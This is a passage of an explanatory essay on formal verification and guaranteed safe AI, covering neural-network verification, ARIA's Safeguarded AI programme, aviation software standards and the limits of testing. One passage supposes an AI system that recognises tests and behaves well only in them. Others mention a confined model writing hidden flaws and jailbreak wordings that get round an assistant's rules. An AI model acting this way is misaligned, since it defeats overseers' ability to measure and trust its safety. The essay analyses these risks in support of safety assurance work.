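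One standard test for verification tools uses 45 small neural networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 units, and each unit is either on or off for a given input. That allows up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a tool has to rule out vast numbers of them at once. Some properties took days to check when researchers first tested these networks. In 2026 the tools had a time limit of about two minutes per property.

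The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs. The tools have to answer only 18 questions about it, each about whether slight changes to certain pixels in one photograph could change the network's answer. The competition also includes two small vision transformers, image classifiers with the same general design as the networks behind chatbots. They have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the proposers made them shallow and narrow so that the tools might be able to handle them. A language model with a billion parameters would be more than ten thousand times as large, and many language models are far larger.

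Training a network to be easy to verify also lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, one network trained this way gets 83.5% of the test pictures right. The leading tool could prove for 66.0% of the pictures that the answer stays right if every colour value shifts by up to 2 on a scale of 255. For shifts of up to 8, the corresponding figures for a network of the same design are 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, the tool had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions and ran out of time on about 5% of them.

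None of this proves that a network recognises dogs. Nobody has a formal specification of a dog, so the researchers start from a picture with a known label and prove something about pictures close to it. Control problems allow more. Nine of them combine a network with a model of the machine it controls, and the task is to determine whether the machine stays safe from every starting state within set limits. This is a small-scale version of guaranteed safe AI, with two to six numbers describing the world and a few thousand parameters in the network.

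Hatfield-Dodds warns that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond such tools. He also calls proofs useless if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers, because the actual model may behave differently from the idealised one. "Useless" seems too strong when a proof leaves a comfortable margin, but rounding has caused problems in the competition. Its earlier rules allowed for rounding errors by letting an input miss the specification slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could score as correct. The organisers tightened the rule in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline cases still depend on the details of the arithmetic.

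The verification tools can have bugs too. The organisers of the competition for these tools award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, and they include problems whose answers they already know. The runner-up in 2026 was a program that two researchers built in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Better tools and faster computers might reduce the obstacle of size. They would not remove the one Andrew Dickson raised in 2024, which is that a proof concerns symbols and the physical world is not made of symbols. The software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 had passed a formal check, which guaranteed that certain internal flaws would not make the program fail but did not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about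 a fifth of the risk. Dickson also asked why, if proofs about physical outcomes were practical, nobody had produced one for a drone or a car, when such a proof would be worth a great deal of money.

The dispute is sharpest over DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines that won't run without a proof of safety. Dickson replied that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading team simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a simulation would also need accurate data about the body's initial state. Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

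Defenders answered that Dickson had attacked the most extravagant version. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. This only requires a program that compares each order with a list, and engineers could plausibly prove that the comparison works. Such a proof would be useful, but it guarantees much less than safety, since a pathogen that isn't on the list would get through.

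Software has a similar problem. Engineers can prove that their own program resists attack, because they have all of its code. To prove that it never harms anyone else's computer, they would need a model of every system it might reach, since a series of ordinary requests could trigger an unknown flaw in, for instance, a database server.

Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete set of laws for everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have reliable rules based on experiments and those laws. He argued that nobody has to verify arbitrary objects, because people can design what they build to be provably safe. He expected AI to make such proofs easy to produce, but also to make attackers much better at finding rare flaws, which testing can easily miss.

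One critic offered to bet that those laws will prove incomplete even for everyday experience, and argued that they help little in practice. Engineers measure how ice behaves rather than calculating it from quantum theory, and they use approximations that hold under particular conditions. Bridge-building rules work because the engineers following them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could probably bring that about while obeying every rule. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice might not survive a powerful adversary, and took this as a reason to want proofs. But a proof that a bridge follows the rules guarantees only what the rules themselves guarantee, so somebody would first have to write rules that hold up against a hostile designer.

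Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the complaint that the world is too complicated to model, and gave three answers. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. An AI dangerous enough to worry about must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate models of the world must be possible. And any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

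The answer about dangerous AI is the weakest of these. An AI needs only one plan that works, and its knowledge may sit in weights that nobody can read, while the people guarding against it need a model that they can audit and that covers every plan. The point about assumptions is better. Hatfield-Dodds complains that guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem into the world model, and would rather people listed the threats directly. But in the shuttle's case the proof adds something to such a list. If the four assumptions hold and the monitor works as designed, a collision can be ruled out without examining how the network drives. Without the proof, a reviewer could check all four assumptions and still not know whether something else could cause a collision.

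Dickson's last objection applies even to a perfect model. A proof describes a design, and a buyer can't easily tell whether the physical machine matches it, with no faulty part or secret back door. Checking is even harder for someone using a chatbot over the internet. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and runs only proved code, but someone would still have to inspect that hardware.

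### Does every safe system have a proof?

Omohundro also made a more ambitious claim in these exchanges, that if a system is actually safe, there is a proof of it. He based this on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929. According to the theorem, if a statement is true in every situation in which a set of axioms is true, then the statement has a finite proof from those axioms. (This holds for first-order logic, the standard language for axioms.)

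The shuttle can be safe even if its safety cannot be proved from the engineers' axioms. Suppose the engineers leave out the assumption about the brakes. The remaining axioms are true both on dry roads and on icy ones where the shuttle crashes, so they cannot be used to prove that it never crashes. Yet the real shuttle may have excellent brakes, run only in a country without ice and never hit anything. Adding the assumption about the brakes restores the proof, but only measurements can show that the assumption is true. If it is false, the shuttle could crash despite the proof.

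The claim also fails for some programs for reasons unrelated to the physical world. Suppose a program checks every possible proof from the standard axioms of mathematics, one by one, and unlocks a door if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the door stays locked forever. But proving this from the same axioms would amount to proving that they are consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind. Stronger axioms would allow a proof for this program, but a similar program would raise the same problem for them.

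For a safe system with a finite number of states and a complete description, a proof of safety exists in principle, because someone could check every state, although the proof might be too long to write down. Omohundro accepted that proofs can be very large and recommended designing systems so that their proofs are short. This is good advice, and it doesn't depend on the completeness theorem.

### What undecidability rules out

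Critics of proof sometimes cite a different set of theorems. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite, running for ever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stopping otherwise. The first program would therefore be wrong about the second.

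Turing showed that no program can decide, for every calculation, whether it will stop. Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Suppose, as an example of a safety property, that a checker could always decide whether a program will ever open a reactor's valves at the wrong moment. We could add an instruction to open the valves at the end of any harmless calculation. The new program would be dangerous if and only if the calculation stops, so the checker could also decide whether any calculation stops, which is impossible.

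Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular programs, such as the withdrawal function or the shuttle's monitor. Programmers can also restrict themselves to programs that are easy to reason about, for instance by giving every loop a fixed number of passes, so that the program is certain to stop. With proof-carrying code, the checker only checks each step of the proof it receives, so it doesn't have to decide anything about the program's behaviour. It rejects the program if a step is wrong or there is no proof.

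Such a checker will reject some safe programs. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider a verifier that never makes a false claim but may answer "don't know". For any such verifier, they construct a program that always stops. People who trust the verifier can easily prove that the program stops, but the verifier can never confirm it. They extend the result to other properties, including some that matter for safety. Engineers can tolerate this limit because they can usually rewrite a rejected program in a form that has a proof.

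The main obstacle for a neural network is the number of cases to check, and again not undecidability. Producing one output from one input takes a fixed number of multiplications and additions, so the calculation always stops, and the properties in the competition are decidable in principle. Rice's theorem becomes relevant when a model runs in a loop, writing and executing programs, because its behaviour can then be as varied as that of any program.

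### What became of Britain's programme

*Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) suggested that scientific world models and mathematical proofs might together ensure that powerful AI interacts with the world as intended. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, then put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. Its aims were to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI's decisions through only with a guarantee, for uses such as balancing an electricity grid, and to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

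In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for the machine-learning part of the programme, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without special funding. ARIA then dropped the next round of projects on physical systems, explaining in *Safeguarded AI* that fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if people can get the same AI without one.

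Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a new plan for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme in May 2026. She judged that international agreement on gatekeepers was now unlikely to come in time, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its portfolio and moved the work into an area called Trust Everything, Everywhere, without affecting any active funding. By December, the programme was inviting teams to use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each result. The programme is due to end in 2027.

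The best-known public attempt at guaranteed safe AI now mostly funds proofs about the software that AI writes, and guaranteeing the behaviour of the AI itself has become a smaller part of the plan. Ammann also qualifies Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that the AI's motives don't matter. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. If an AI also helps to write those, its reliability matters a great deal.

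### Proving only a part

Ammann's plan still includes physical systems in which a main controller works alongside a monitor and a backup controller, and the guarantee covers all three together. The shuttle is a small example, with the brakes as the backup. It also shows how the provable top layer that Muehlhauser had in mind for an early AGI could work, because the proof covers a few lines of arithmetic while the network does the difficult driving.

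Language models can have a proved layer too, but the property is harder to choose. One problem in the 2026 competition concerns sentences that ask a chatbot whether it is human, or that ask for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units sorts them into two classes. The proposers reword each sentence in many ways and draw a 30-dimensional box around the numbers for all the versions. A tool then tries to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proposers suggest using such networks as filters in front of larger models. But the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a rewording they didn't think of may land outside the box.

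The scaffold is a better candidate for proof because it is ordinary code. Proofs about such code are also getting easier to produce. AI agents did much of the work when a Google DeepMind team verified Signal's encryption code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Engineers could prove that the scaffold confines a model to one folder and stops it from sending anything over the network without a person's approval. Like the shuttle proof, these proofs would hold whatever the model's output.

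They would also leave it free to do anything inside those limits. A model confined to one folder can still write a program there with a hidden flaw, which an engineer later copies out and runs. A person who approves its messages may approve a misleading one. Tighter permissions reduce these risks but also make the model less useful, as with the shuttle that always assumes ice. The shuttle can at least stop to be safe, and it can use a distance to decide when. An assistant that only answers questions about medicines has no such simple test for separating a correct dose from a lethal one. Even if engineers proved that it had no access to files, networks or other users, it could still answer with a lethal dose.

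## What do aviation, rail, nuclear power and other industries demand of software?

Industries that already trust software with people's lives rarely require a proof that it is correct, even for programs small enough to prove. Regulators and standards bodies assign software an assurance level based on how much harm a failure could do, and they demand more evidence at higher levels. No major safety standard requires developers to show that a program is free of bugs.

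### How aviation grades software

An aircraft maker's engineers start with the aircraft rather than its code, listing the ways each system could fail and sorting the failures by their worst effect. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, describes five classes of failure in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A failure in the mildest class might leave passengers without films. A catastrophic failure kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

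The class also decides how much work the software needs. The main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA issued in 2011. It has five levels, and all but the lowest come with a list of objectives, such as testing every requirement. Some objectives also require someone other than the person who did the work to check it. Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, gives the number of objectives at each level. The limits on failures come from the FAA.

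| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Most failures allowed, per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives with an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 | 33 |
| **B** | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 21 |
| **C** | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 8 |
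| **D** | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | 5 |
| **E** | None | No limit | 0 | 0 |

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and judges software by its role in a particular aircraft. The same program could therefore be level D in one aircraft and level A in another.

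The biggest jump in work is between levels D and C. At level D, developers have to test the program against its high-level requirements, such as warning the crew when the cabin loses pressure. From level C upwards, they also have to test each piece of code against its detailed requirements and measure how much of the code their tests ran. Levels B and A have almost the same number of objectives, but level A requires more independent checks and a stricter measure of test coverage.

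### The coverage test at level A

At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) defines this as showing that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome.

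Suppose a program should sound a fire alarm if a sensor detects smoke or if the temperature is too high. The decision has two conditions, smoke and heat, so there are four possible tests. The table shows what a correct program and two faulty versions do.

| Test | Correct program: smoke or heat | Faulty: smoke and heat | Faulty: exactly one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smoke only** | Alarm | Silent | Alarm |
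| **Heat only** | Alarm | Silent | Alarm |
| **Neither** | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| **Both** | Alarm | Alarm | Silent |

Testing with both smoke and heat, then with neither, makes the decision come out true once and false once, which is enough for level B. If a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the code would still pass. For level A, the testers would also have to show that smoke and heat each affect the decision on their own, which means testing with only one of them present. The alarm would stay silent, and the testers would find the bug.

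Three tests fully cover the correct program. Comparing "smoke only" with "neither" shows that smoke matters, and comparing "heat only" with "neither" shows that heat does. But the same tests also fully cover the version that sounds the alarm only when exactly one condition is present, and that version passes all three. It would stay silent in a fire with both smoke and heat. A careful tester would probably try "both" anyway, though the coverage rule doesn't require it.

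The rule doesn't require testing every combination of conditions because there can be far too many. A decision with *n* conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC can need as few as *n* + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues report that five pieces of level A equipment contained about 20,000 logical expressions. Four in five of those expressions had a single condition, so MC/DC adds nothing to the level B rule for them. Two expressions had 36 conditions or more. Trying every combination of 36 conditions would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second.

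Coverage also cannot reveal a requirement the programmer forgot to implement. If the alarm program never checks the temperature, its code has only one condition, and two tests, one with smoke and one without, cover it completely. Developers therefore have to write their tests from the requirements rather than from the code. Measuring coverage afterwards helps with the opposite problem, because code that no test has reached may do something nobody asked for.

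Not all the software in a critical system has to meet the strictest level. Rushby describes guidance under which a level A system can combine a complicated program at level C with a simple monitor at level A, as long as anything that coordinates them is also level A. The shuttle and its monitor follow this basic design, although nobody has shown that the shuttle's network would meet level C.

### Proof as a substitute for tests

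Aircraft makers may use formal proof but don't have to. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, sets out how a proof can replace some of the testing. A 2011 presentation of the draft, *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, said developers could use "as much or as little" as they chose, and that some testing would always be necessary.

Airbus engineers had already been proving pieces of critical software for the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport, as *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes. They wrote the detailed requirements for each function as logical statements about its inputs and outputs, wrote the function in C, and gave both to a proof tool. Because the proof covered the C code, they also had to check that the compiler, which translates C into processor instructions, preserved what they had proved. They still tested how the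 pieces worked together, including the timing and the hardware.

A developer who replaces tests with proof needs another way to do what coverage measurement does. For example, engineers have to justify every assumption in the proof, check that the requirements specify an output for every possible input, and look for code that can never run. No formal tool can detect every missing requirement, so people still have to review the requirements.

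Airbus found that proof took less effort overall than testing the same pieces of software, mainly because engineers could rerun the proofs automatically after a change. That is a good commercial reason to use proof, especially as Moy and Ledinot report that aircraft projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. Some of the best-known proofs in aviation were therefore done to save work, not because a regulator required them.

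### Where one in a billion comes from

Rushby derives the limit for catastrophic failures by considering 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly 100 × 3,000 × 33 = 9.9 million hours, or about 10⁷. Regulators want a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of the type. If the aircraft has ten subsystems that could each fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are a hundred possible failures. Their combined probability must stay within about one in 10⁷ per hour, so each can have a probability of at most one in 10⁹ per hour.

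If all hundred failures were exactly as likely as the limit allows, the fleet could expect about one catastrophe in its lifetime, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%. A type with 5,000 aircraft, each flying the same hours, could expect about 50. So the calculation gives the intended result only if most of the failures are much less likely than the limit allows.

British regulators reached the same figure in a different way when certifying Concorde. According to the FAA, they estimated in the 1960s that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde's systems to do better than that, so they set a limit of one in 10 million flight hours for all such failures together. Checking that total directly proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred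 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, allowing each one in a billion flight hours. The number has not changed since, although it rests on a rough accident estimate and an assumed count of failures.

The FAA keeps the one-in-a-billion figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It does not treat the figure as a target for accidents, or as sufficient on its own. A calculation that puts a failure below that figure isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, the FAA also prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A maker that relies on one very reliable part has to add a second safeguard.

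Engineers can often estimate how frequently a pump or a sensor breaks. They cannot test complicated software for a billion hours to estimate how often it fails, so the FAA accepts the DO-178C objectives instead. A developer reaches level A by completing the 71 objectives, without having to show that the program fails less than once in a billion hours.

### What other industries require

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controller that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure rises. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. According to Jones and Thomas (2020), in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*, a SIL 4 function in continuous use may fail dangerously at most once in 10⁸ hours. Each lower level allows ten times as many failures as the one above it. Several industries, including rail, cars and nuclear power, have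 adapted the standard to their own equipment, according to *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020).

The industries don't all grade software in the same way. Under ISO 26262, the grade of a car's system depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether the driver could prevent the accident. A steering fault that an attentive driver can correct gets a lower grade than it would in a car without a driver. IEC 62304 divides medical software into three classes, based on whether a failure could cause no injury, minor injury, or serious injury or death.

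Nuclear engineers usually separate the system that runs the reactor from the protection system that shuts it down. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the protection system needs only a few measurements, such as coolant flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, because its task is to keep the reactor inside a safe range. It can therefore be much simpler than a program that models the core in detail. Engineers also specify in advance the worst events the plant must survive, such as the largest credible tsunami.

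Unlike all of these, Common Criteria covers security. Its seven levels describe how thoroughly an evaluator has examined a product, and the buyer decides which level is enough. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that formal methods become compulsory just above level 6. An earlier version of Common Criteria required them just above level 5. Even at level 7, the formal work covers the specification and design, but developers don't have to prove the code.

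| Standard | Field | Grades | Is formal proof required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DO-178C, with DO-333** | Aircraft | A (strictest) to E | Optional, and can replace some tests |
| **IEC 61508** | Industrial safety systems | SIL 1 to 4 (strictest) | Recommended above SIL 1 |
| **EN 50128** | Rail | SIL 0 to 4 (strictest) | Recommended, most strongly at SIL 3 and 4 |
| **ISO 26262** | Cars | A to D (strictest) | Recommended for critical components |
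| **IEC 62304** | Medical-device software | A to C (strictest) | Optional |
| **IEC 61513, 60880 and 62138** | Nuclear power | By importance to safety | Not required, but developers must verify the software rigorously |
| **Common Criteria** | Security of computer products | 1 to 7 (strictest) | Formal work required just above level 6 |

It makes sense that the strictest formal requirement is in a security standard. A rare bug in a railway signal does harm only if the circumstances that trigger it happen to arise, but an attacker may look for a bug and trigger it on purpose. Omohundro wanted proofs for much the same reason.

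One safety standard used to require proof. In 1989, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a draft of Defence Standard 00-55 that would require suppliers to specify and verify safety-critical software formally. Several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw it, but the ministry issued it in 1991, applied it to a system that helps ships operate helicopters, and kept the requirement in the full version of 1997. The next version recommended civil standards, including DO-178 and IEC 61508, which do not require proof. Jones and Thomas also report that large European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods compulsory at SIL 4.

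Cost is one explanation for this resistance, but companies also worried that using proof would lead regulators to expect it. Thomas attended a meeting at NATS, which runs Britain's air traffic control, before it ordered a new system. Somebody objected that if NATS gave its regulator formal proofs, the regulator might demand evidence that strong every time. NATS went ahead, and the supplier delivered the system using formal methods. The objection shows that a standard can remain weak partly because the companies it covers don't want to reveal that a stronger one is practical.

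### Accepting the risk that remains

If developers don't have to remove every bug, somebody has to decide when to stop looking. British law's test is whether risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, employers must reduce risks until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable whatever the benefit. It regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as low enough to need little further work. ALARP mainly matters between these limits.

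Suppose a factory robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing its operator, and a second sensor would halve that. Over 20 years, the sensor would prevent an average of one death for every thousand robots. If it costs £1,000 per robot, the factory would spend £1 million for each life saved, and the regulator would expect it to buy the sensor. If it costs £1 million, the factory would spend £1 billion for each life saved and could reasonably refuse. Whether the factory may accept the original risk therefore depends on the cost of reducing it.

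Under ALARP, proof is one more safeguard to weigh against its cost. When a proof takes specialists several years, a company can argue that testing is enough. That argument becomes harder as AI makes proofs cheaper, because ALARP depends on what is practicable now. The person at the NATS meeting was therefore right to worry about precedent.

ALARP cannot be used to decide how much risk people should accept in the first place. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a social and political question, because the people who bear a risk are often not the ones who benefit. People tolerate deaths on the road more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains. One judgement is that they would tolerate self-driving cars only if the risk of death were a hundred times smaller than with human drivers.

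Developers present their reasons for accepting the remaining risk in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the shuttle, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to carry passengers on one particular road. The case would break this down into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

- The monitor's program follows the braking rule. The evidence is the proof.
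- The brakes can slow the shuttle by at least 5 metres per second each second. The evidence is measurements on this road, with worn brakes and a full load.
- The shuttle doesn't run on ice. The evidence is the operator's procedure and records showing that staff follow it.
- A faulty distance sensor makes the shuttle stop. The evidence is tests with deliberately broken sensors.

The proof is sound without the other three claims, but passengers' safety depends on all four. A good reviewer would also ask what the case leaves out, such as a person stepping into the road. The developers would then have to add a safeguard or state that they accept the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped develop safety cases, say the main dangers are complacency and a tendency to look for evidence that confirms what the developers already believe. They recommend keeping a record of doubts and their answers in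 the case itself, so that later reviewers can see them.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps, and find that guaranteed safe AI covers only three, one for each of its parts. They find no explicit place in it for listing the hazards, checking that the safety requirements deal with them, or making an overall safety case. They regard these three omitted steps as the most important and difficult, and the ones where engineers most often go wrong. This is a fair criticism of the proposal as a complete method, although its supporters could add the missing steps without giving up proof.

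### Do the standards work?

Nobody has measured how much the standards reduce failures, which is their obvious weakness. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway accept that software in industries such as aviation has a good safety record, but they say little is known about whether the standards work, or even what "work" would mean. People often assume that a program is safe because its developers followed the standard, but that assumption needs evidence.

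Rushby illustrated the problem with the 1992 version, DO-178B. Level C had 57 objectives for failures limited to 1 in 100,000 per hour, and level B had 65 for failures limited to 1 in 10 million per hour. He asked why eight extra objectives should make software a hundred times less likely to fail. Level A is even harder to explain, because it added only one objective, MC/DC, and the limit fell by another factor of a hundred. MC/DC shows that tests have exercised the program's logic, but the tests don't represent the situations that aircraft meet in flight, so they cannot give a failure rate.

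An experiment to settle this would be almost impossible. Researchers would need many programs for the same task, some built to level B and others to level A. No airline would agree to fly the level B versions, and the programs would have to run long enough to show differences in failures that should almost never occur.

Defenders of the standards can point to their record in service. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that no deaths had resulted from software that failed to implement its requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby reported that no accident of a modern aircraft had come from a failure to verify software against its specification. Developers achieved this mostly through code reviews, automated analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. This is strong evidence that safety-critical software does not always need proof.

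The record is weaker evidence for the standards themselves. Aircraft also have duplicate systems, trained pilots, regulators involved early in the design, and makers who change their software slowly. Nobody can tell from the record how much each of these contributed, or whether level A software is any better than the same team would have produced at level B. Counting only deaths also leaves out near misses. In 2008 an Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down off the coast of Western Australia and injured more than a hundred people, and Rushby lists the incident among those in which the requirements were wrong.

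Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all the accidents of modern aircraft to mistakes of that kind. Their clearest example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Its software pushed the nose down when a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing's safety analysis had not dealt properly with that fault, even though the rules forbid a single failure from causing a catastrophe. A proof that the code met its requirements would have succeeded without preventing the crashes.

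The record also comes from programs whose requirements people could write down in detail and trace to particular lines of code. Much of an AI system's scaffold fits this description, so developers could apply the methods of DO-178C there, but they would learn very little by applying them to the model. The code that runs a neural network contains few decisions, so a handful of tests could achieve the coverage required at level A without showing whether the model's answers are safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that systems with learned components need new standards and test methods, which standards bodies have only begun to write.

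## Can testing show a tiny failure rate, and what does a proof add?

Testing cannot practically show that software meets the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and the same arithmetic limits what testing can show about an AI system. A proof gives a different kind of evidence, which assessors can also turn into a probability.

### How much testing a claim needs

If a program fails at a steady average rate of λ times per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λ*t*). After *t* hours without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*t*, because a higher rate would have given such a run less than about a 5% chance (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Likewise, after *n* tasks without a failure, the rate is probably below 3 in *n*. If testers see one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7.

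To show a rate below one failure per billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) set a requirement ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, and calculated the average wait for a single failure. The wait was about 114,000 years with ten copies of the system running and 114 years with 10,000. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

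Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an assessor who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for *t* hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours. Such an assessor would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure to give the program an even chance of running for another billion. Someone with only 1,000 hours of tests could give it an even chance of running for a million hours only by more or less believing that before testing.

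Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini examined a command and control system whose testers fixed a fault after each failure. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so cautious testers would start the test over after every fix.

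Testing is much more useful for modest claims. A reactor's protection system has to act only when something goes wrong, so its requirement is a probability of failure per demand. If the system handles 30,000 simulated demands without failing, testers can claim a failure rate below one in 10,000. Rushby considers claims down to about that level feasible, provided the test demands occur with the same frequencies as real ones. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

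### Ten thousand tasks without a failure

Suppose an AI assistant completes 10,000 test tasks without doing anything harmful. Its true failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, ten million tasks a day would lead to 3,000 harmful failures a day. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take three billion tasks without a harmful failure.

Running three billion tasks on computers would be far easier than flying aircraft for three billion hours, but someone or something would have to judge every result. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is right. If an AI grader misses a random tenth of the harmful answers, the upper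 limit on the failure rate rises only from 3 in *n* to 3.3 in *n*. But if it never recognises one particular kind of harm, even three billion clean results give no information about that kind.

The limit also holds only if the test tasks are a fair sample of the real ones. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the testers left out, and the assistant fails on one in ten of these. It then fails on average at least once in 1,000 requests, more than three times the supposed limit. Conventional software has this problem too. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one setting from tests in a different one. The problem can be acute for learned systems. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised,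 warns that each new patient might differ from the data a medical model was trained on.

Attackers deliberately choose inputs that cause failures. Once somebody finds a wording that gets round an assistant's rules, thousands of people can copy it, so a failure that random testing would find once in a billion tasks could happen many times a day. Testers can hire people to attack the system, but the results don't give a failure rate either, because they depend on the attackers' skill and persistence. *Science of Safe AI* adds that much research on robustness assumes narrow, artificial attacks, such as tiny changes to an image, when the real changes may be rain, fog or an altered scene.

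An AI system that can tell when people are testing it creates a more basic difficulty. Suppose it always behaves well in tests it recognises, and it recognises 90% of them. Only the other 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks would show how it behaves when it believes the task is real, so the limit on its failure rate would be 3 in 1,000. If it recognised every test, the tests would set no limit. The testers can't make this correction with confidence, because they don't know which tests the system recognised.

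Developers also keep changing their models. A model with new weights is a new program, and results for the old one apply to it only as far as someone can argue that the two behave alike. *Science of Safe AI* identifies a significant gap in medicine, where researchers lack statistical tools for models that developers retrain as new patient data arrive. The workshop's participants thought that statistical verification suited learned models more naturally than formal verification, but its guarantees are only probabilistic and no better than the sample they are based on.

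### Would several independent versions help?

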